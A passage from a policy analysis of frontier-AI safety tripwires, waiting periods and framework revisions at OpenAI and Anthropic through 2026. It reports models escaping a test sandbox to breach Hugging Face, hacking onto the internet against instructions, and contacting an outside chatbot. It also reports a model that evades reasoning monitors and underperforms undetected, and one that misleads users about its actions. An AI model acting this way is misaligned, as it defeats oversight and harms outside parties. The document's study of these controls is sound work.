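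Waiting for the longer record delays the response to faster progress. By the time the fivefold rule triggers, the developer has made 15 months' worth of normal progress in three months. If new safeguards take another two months, the developer will make ten more months' worth before they are ready. The pace may also keep rising, because the latest model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is backward-looking and therefore regard it as a minimum.

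The test can miss an acceleration if it covers only public models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks somebody looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, which would probably require outside auditors.

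Finding the cause of an acceleration is harder than detecting it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible, but it still had to judge how much was due to AI and how much to better ideas, more staff or an unusually slow baseline. It warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for unusual growth in computation and in scores on AI research tasks. They also argue that acceleration calls for more safety work whatever its cause, because other dangers will arrive sooner. That is a good argument for setting the tripwire to respond to acceleration regardless of cause, and using the cause only to choose the response.

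The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose a developer gains 15 points in the first year, and each later year's gain is 1.5 times the previous year's. In the fifth year it gains about 76 points, or five times the original rate. If analysts compared each year only with the one before, they would find a speed-up of 1.5 times every year and never trigger the rule.

A tripwire for faster progress could miss a real acceleration if its baseline is refitted to recent data, as METR's time horizons show. Since 2024, horizons have doubled every 89 days, about 2.4 times as fast as the old seven-month trend. That would trigger a tripwire set at twice the old rate, but the same models show no acceleration against a trend refitted to the years since 2024. METR had good reason to update its forecast, but a tripwire should keep its original baseline. Epoch's rate of 14 to 15 points a year has a similar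 problem as a baseline, because it already includes any acceleration in 2025 and 2026.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits the speed of progress without anyone having to measure it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal "speed limit" as one of five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

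The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company had not reached that point but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The waiting period would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

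Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use that model only for safety and alignment work, not for capabilities research. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary measures, including a delayed training run, as experiments, not permanent commitments. He admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require.

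If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build a better one, this cycle can repeat at most about four times a year, however fast the models work. The actual delay is smaller than the sum of the waits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated this delay using a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project.

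| Waiting period | Most turns of the loop per year | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 6 to 4 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release a series of small updates, none significant alone, and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period.

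Some measurement is still needed, but it is much easier than showing that AI has doubled the pace of progress. An inspector with access to a company's records could check when training ended and when the company began using the new model to develop its successors. The exemption for safety work would cause more disputes, since a better method for supervising models may also make them more capable.

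### OpenAI's evolving limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "these limits can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

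OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would also control the pace of progress. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, so they could advance only as fast as their safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That would be hard to meet if OpenAI applied it strictly. According to OpenAI's own system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

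Altman and Brockman propose measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes OpenAI as calling perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ". OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

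Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it is useful for spotting trends. Anthropic had planned to track effective compute in a similar way in its first policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It also would not have reflected the gains that larger token allowances brought on The Last Ones. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

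The proposal leaves the tripwires to be agreed on later. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Amodei's waiting period is cruder, but a legislature could write it into law now.

### Too weak, or harmful?

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers 60 to 90 days too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align a system far more capable than people. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He also prefers caps on the computation companies devote to AI research over rules that let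 them advance whenever they can show improved safeguards.

Others doubt that Anthropic will support strict rules. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. His criticism is a reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, but it has little bearing on whether a waiting period would work.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the plan is dangerous because it depends on the regulator. He objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could stop it, and that large companies with many lawyers would write rules that keep competitors out. His first objection applies more to a general power to block models than to a fixed number of days, which leaves officials little to decide. It becomes stronger if an agency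 can extend the period as it sees fit. On the second objection, Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so most of the immediate burden would fall on the incumbents.

Slower progress also delays the benefits. Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. For now, they would prepare the means to slow down without assuming that governments will need to use them. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

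The most serious objection is that a mandatory wait could shrink American laboratories' lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. If Lifland's estimates are right and only American companies had to wait, a 60-to-90-day rule would delay their automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, or about 30 to 80 percent of that lead. If an agency doubled the waiting period, the delay could use up the whole lead. Amodei would try to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, while Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make AI safe would need China's agreement.

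## What happened when tripwires were reached

Most limits on the speed of progress are still proposals, but developers have been reaching capability thresholds since May 2025. Developers have also paused training and cancelled a release when no threshold required it, and these cases can be compared with those where a threshold was reached.

### Five possible responses

A developer whose model reaches a tripwire can add safeguards, narrow the release, hold the model back, stop training or revise the limit. The hypothetical developer has 3 in 10,000 left in its risk budget, but its best safeguards only reduce its next model's risk to 6 in 10,000. If selling only to vetted customers halves the remaining misuse, the model just fits the budget.

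Withholding a model from release removes the risk that customers will misuse it. But the developer still has the weights and usually keeps using them, so thieves or malicious employees could still misuse the model, and the model itself could still cause harm. Stopping training keeps the model from becoming more capable but leaves these same risks.

Revising a limit doesn't lower the risk, although it may be justified if the limit was badly drawn. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it set aside the literal wording of its upper biological threshold for Claude Opus 4.7.

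### Precautionary ratings for biology and hacking

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a model needed the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the Level 3 safeguards from the first day, although it had not established that the model had the ability.

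Classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, blocked a narrow range of help with such weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes it harder to steal such large files unnoticed.

On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary Level 2 safeguards. The threshold explains why the company treated Opus 4 differently, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a tripwire changing a decision.

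OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later said that in June it had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, testing and security as its models approached the High threshold.

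The company prepared for hacking risks in the same way. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company was planning as though any new model could pose a High risk. It was also training its models to handle harmful requests safely and setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber-defenders. On 5 February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High risk for cyber, again as a precaution.

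In all three cases, the safeguards were in place at launch. This is how a tripwire should work when a developer forecasts well and leaves a buffer. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company finished its safeguards in time or fixed a launch date and then decided that whatever it had by then was enough.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyber. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, did not reach a cyber tripwire because Anthropic's policy no longer included one.

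Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5. It kept the model off general sale and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in important software. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that vetted access to a model like this would add far less cybercrime than a public service with strong filters. If they are right, Anthropic chose the safer response even though it had no threshold.

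OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before it could release GPT-5.5, but no cyber commitment prevented Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to anyone or widening access at any time. Anthropic's restraint in April is evidence about its managers' judgement that month, and customers and regulators had no written rule from which to predict it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most fully documented public case of a developer reaching its highest tripwire. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

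On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating. Some of the evidence it published does not bear directly on the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but that test measures how well a model exploits known flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data might have included test material.

The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is much closer to what the threshold describes.

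Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that a few are not "many". OpenAI drew the more cautious conclusion, which counts in its favour, but the decision still depended on its own interpretation of the threshold.

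### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI began adding safeguards as soon as it could not rule out the capability. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and better protected the model's weights. It also had monitors read Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

Astra training that met the new security requirements continued. But on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still paused, waiting to move to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment work first. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute needed for the monitored work, so the precautions added substantial overhead even where they caused no delay.

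OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

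The safeguards had to cover both attackers who misuse the model and a model that acts without permission. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight jailbreaks would still have a roughly even chance that at least one worked. Classifiers and account monitoring add protection, so the chance of real misuse should be lower, but OpenAI gave no combined figure for all the layers in its announcement.

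To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave models a very hard task in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though these runs can't rule out rare attempts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had found Astra less likely to break safety rules in general, but the monitors meant to catch misbehavior if its training failed had become less reliable just as the model's hacking ability reached the top threshold.

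### Did the response meet the framework?

At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk both during development and before release. It also requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI has a good case that it satisfied the requirement for release. It delayed parts of the work, strengthened the safeguards, tested them and withheld the most dangerous features. But the requirement doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so outsiders can see that the risk went down but can't tell whether it went down enough. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

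The halt is harder to assess because it depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI gave Astra the rating, the company had already chosen its safeguards and had nothing left to halt. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI carried out only a partial halt, because work that met the new controls continued. A developer could defend this by saying that it had specified the controls the same day, but specified controls may not yet be working, and on 18 August OpenAI said it was still implementing some of the stronger requirements.

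Astra must have gained most of its skill in training before 7 August, while OpenAI did not yet require monitoring of all its tool use. A safety buffer should prevent this by applying stricter controls before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI had rated every previous model High at most, and its test results went from that to "cannot rule out Critical" within days.

The tripwire changed what OpenAI did, and the response served the framework's purpose. But it has not been proven that OpenAI fully complied with the halt. OpenAI should also have specified in the framework whether a suspected Critical model triggers the same duties as a confirmed one.

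### Stops after agents escaped

In July 2026, before the warning about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and broken into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual guardrails, and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face's content included the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it had pulled back another internal model after several incidents. In one, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them.

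GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High for cyber, below Critical, so the top threshold gave no warning of the break-in. The danger came from the models' inclinations as well as their skill. OpenAI's framework did little to address those inclinations because it listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", for which the company was still developing tests and had set no thresholds.

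After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The statement of 18 August gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but the account of 1 September links the two-week pause only to the break-in. The break-in was probably the main cause of the pause, and the cyber threshold was probably a further reason to delay the largest run.

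OpenAI also set a tripwire for the next emergency, based on a model's behaviour. If its monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, several times longer than the intended 30 minutes.

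OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. This fixes the mechanical part of September's failure, but people or monitors still have to decide to stop a job, and the 35 seconds don't include the time that takes.

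### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused.

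CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. That improvement may be related to the fault, since a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult may also keep going when it should ask. OpenAI said the model had missed its bar but did not publish a passing score. If OpenAI had set a passing score in advance, this would count as a tripwire for alignment. Without one, the public knows only that managers judged the results too poor. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

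On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei presented it as holding the company to a higher standard and said he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

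Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and its training data and tasks safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These measures are substantial, but the restart depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied, which is hard for outsiders to check.

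The delay also came a few weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which some people took to mean that the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Amodei did not present the delay as a response to that threshold. If Anthropic had crossed it, the policy would have been a stronger basis for a delay than a voluntary measure, which a company can end whenever it likes.

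### OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews

Many of the problems of 2026 happened before release, when a framework built around launch decisions was least useful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process that starts much earlier, in which a model goes through three stages and needs a safety review before moving to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In the internal stage, employees use the model for real work and can connect it to the wider internet, company messages and code. The company then depends more on the model's alignment, monitoring, and controls that stop the model from sending sensitive data to unauthorised places. The last stage is external release.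 At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its guidelines cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring, the remaining risk, and how to pause or reverse a run. They call for written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run might go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

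Under an ordinary tripwire, work continues until a test shows a dangerous capability or fails to rule one out. Requiring a safety case changes the default when nobody is sure, because work can't start until somebody has made the case that it is safe. This gives the company a reason to gather evidence early, and it means that a danger no one wrote into the framework can still hold a model back.

A weak safety case can still win approval. Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and so give earlier warning.

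Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a broader objection to Amodei's proposed legislation. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. The same could happen inside a company, where the people approving a run also want its results. A preset test score guards against this better than an argument, because a manager can't reinterpret a number as easily.

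OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. The assessors' access to unreleased models and internal records should make it harder for a poor safety case to go unchallenged.

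### Which tripwires changed a decision

The table separates the condition each company had published from what prompted it to act.

| Case | Published threshold | What prompted action | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Ability not ruled out | Stricter safeguards | In place at launch |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution | Added safeguards | In place at launch |
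| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | Precaution | Added safeguards | In place at launch |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High, cyber | High rating | Added safeguards | In place at launch |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None for cyber | Judgement | Access for selected organisations only | In place at announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical, cyber | Ability not ruled out, then Critical rating | Partial pause, safeguards, strongest features withheld | Just under four weeks |
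| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | None for escaping agents | Hugging Face break-in, then concern about Astra | Training paused | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | None for escaping agents | Contact with an outside chatbot | Training and testing paused | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None published for alignment | Poor alignment results | Release cancelled | No release |
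| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None cited | Judgement | Pretraining delayed | At least six weeks |

Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra are the best evidence that a tripwire can change a decision. Sonnet 4 is a useful comparison for Opus 4 because it shows how Anthropic handled a model it could clear on the same day. For Astra, the framework defined the dangerous ability and required action before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of the project. The three High ratings also led to safeguards, but there is less evidence that those launches would have gone differently without a threshold.

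No capability threshold kept a finished model off the market in these cases. When a model reached one, its developer added safeguards and released it, which the developer's policy allows. The one cancelled release followed poor alignment results, and the long interruptions to training followed break-ins or a chief executive's decision. Astra's partial pause is the main exception, although OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of Hugging Face.

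The comparison is rough because companies choose much of what they disclose. A threshold may also lead a company to prepare safeguards a year ahead or to drop a risky project, and neither would appear in the table. Incidents give warning only by doing harm, and the harm can fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in though it had no part in OpenAI's decisions.

Developers could turn lessons from these incidents into tripwires. For example, a company could commit that if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, it will stop every run with the same network access and restart only after it has closed the gap and an independent tester has failed to reopen it. OpenAI did much of this in September, but it had to decide the scope of the pause and the conditions for restarting after the model had got out.

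## Making the commitment hold

A company that sets its own limits can change them. Suppose the hypothetical developer has promised to hold back any model that solves 60 or more of 100 hacking tasks until stronger safeguards are in place. Its newest model solves 64. The day before launch, the managers announce that the test was misleading and raise the tripwire to 70. They may be right, because ten of the tasks might depend on an old flaw that software companies have since fixed. But they could give the same explanation if the test was sound and the safeguards were six months late.

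People who set limits for models that don't exist yet will sometimes have to revise those limits. Anthropic, for instance, had good reason to drop a sixfold safety buffer that its tests could not establish. A ban on all revisions would keep bad limits in force. Outsiders need either a way to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or evades the commitment, or a limit that the developer can't change alone.

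### A correction or an escape?

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect on whether a developer moved a tripwire honestly. Moving the tripwire while its best model solves 20 tasks gains the developer nothing right away, whereas moving it after a model solves 64 lets the developer launch that model. But people discover most faults in a rule when they first try to apply it, so honest corrections often come at suspicious moments too.

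A correction is easier to trust if someone had described the fault before the awkward result came in, and if the developer also looks for faults that would make the limit too loose. A team that removes misleading tasks but never asks which dangerous skills the test misses will make every model look safer. The correction should still leave some protection against the original danger, such as a better test of the same ability.

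The best evidence is the model's result under the old rule. A developer could promise that any looser limit will apply only to models whose training starts after the change. The model that scored 64 would still have to wait for its safeguards. This might delay one launch even when the correction is honest, but managers could no longer avoid a delay by rewriting the rule.

### How Anthropic revised its pledge to pause

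Anthropic has repeatedly published revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The table lists the main revisions Anthropic has published since then, along with the events that came shortly before them.

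| Version | What Anthropic changed | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the interval between tests to six months and removed the sixfold buffer | It had finished a round of tests three days late and could not show that some tests provided the buffer |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from its Level 3 security standard | It was eight days from releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard |
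| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause and the lower threshold for automated AI research | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out the lower threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified that "doubling" means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons | It had conceded that many models met the old wording if taken literally |

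The first change looks like a correction, because a three-day delay was trivial and Anthropic wanted more thorough tests. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic was about to apply the Level 3 standard for the first time, and a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outside hacker. But the company called the revision minor, and the old wording had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. An auditor could have settled the question by checking whether Anthropic's security met the old wording on the day it released Opus 4.

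In February 2026, Anthropic removed its research threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy kept only the much higher threshold of two years' progress in one year, and left the strong argument about risk as a recommendation to the whole industry.

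This revision looks the most like an escape, because Anthropic removed a duty just as it was about to apply. But the company had promised in November 2025 to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It kept that promise for Opus 4.6, and the Risk Reports introduced by version 3.0 cover some of the same ground. So the public probably lost less information than the rule change suggests, though the rules no longer require the argument to succeed.

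The May 2026 rewording is easier to defend as a correction, because the old text covered models that Anthropic did not think posed the danger it was meant to address. But in April the company had already set that text aside for Claude Opus 4.7 and judged the model by a rule it had not yet written down.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the pledge to pause. The first was that a careful developer who stops alone lets careless ones set the pace, an argument it also makes about marginal risk. The second was that the pledge had given it an incentive to overlook evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring this could trigger enormous costs. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite and called the move away from an implied unilateral pause the biggest change in it.

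Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing Level 3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now among its recommendations for all developers. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as ambitious but not as "hard commitments".

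Williams and Freund reacted badly at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge had made doing so more damaging to its reputation. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports.

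They came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used an escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. They preferred what it did, which was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. But they argued that if no company can stop alone without falling behind, Anthropic should push harder for laws that would make all of them stop.

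A developer that faces a heavy penalty for declaring a danger will be reluctant to declare it. Anthropic cited this incentive when it weakened its required response to a declared danger, but it kept the decision to declare for itself. It could have removed the incentive by letting somebody else decide, so this argument alone doesn't justify the weaker response. The argument about competitors is stronger, and one company can't resolve that problem by changing its own policy.

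The Roadmap has had at least one success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months before its deadline. The goal was for the system to match the combined findings of everyone in the company's public bounty programme, and Anthropic tested it against bounties it had run since April. Although Anthropic assessed the result itself, it is easy to hold a company to a goal this specific.

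The consequences of reaching a threshold are now less clear. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, version 3.0 required Anthropic to respond by pursuing the relevant goals in the Roadmap, which the company can also change.

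### When a competitor goes first

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause tied to competitors' behaviour from the start, similar to the one Karnofsky later suggested. Williams and Freund traced how it broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

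Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from a lower level for the strongest measures and moves up if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how well the rivals protect their models, which is nearly always, because that uncertainty no longer keeps the strong safeguards in place.

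When OpenAI announced its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it set conditions for relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's high-risk model. It must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

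The last condition can prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through 5 percent of attempted misuse and a rival releases a similar model that lets through 10 percent. OpenAI could relax its safeguards to let through 9 percent at most. If the rival had the same clause, it could not then cite OpenAI's model to justify weakening its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be better. Without the condition, each company could cite the other's latest release to justify weaker safeguards. But outsiders would need measurements of both companies' safeguards to check compliance, and OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions have been met.

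Google DeepMind says its framework depends on other organisations providing similar protection. This statement is looser because the company doesn't say what it would do if they didn't.

Competitor clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works and can adopt it at a similar cost. But a promise can also depend so heavily on rivals that it never applies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, makes this complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same.

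### OpenAI's missing rewrite

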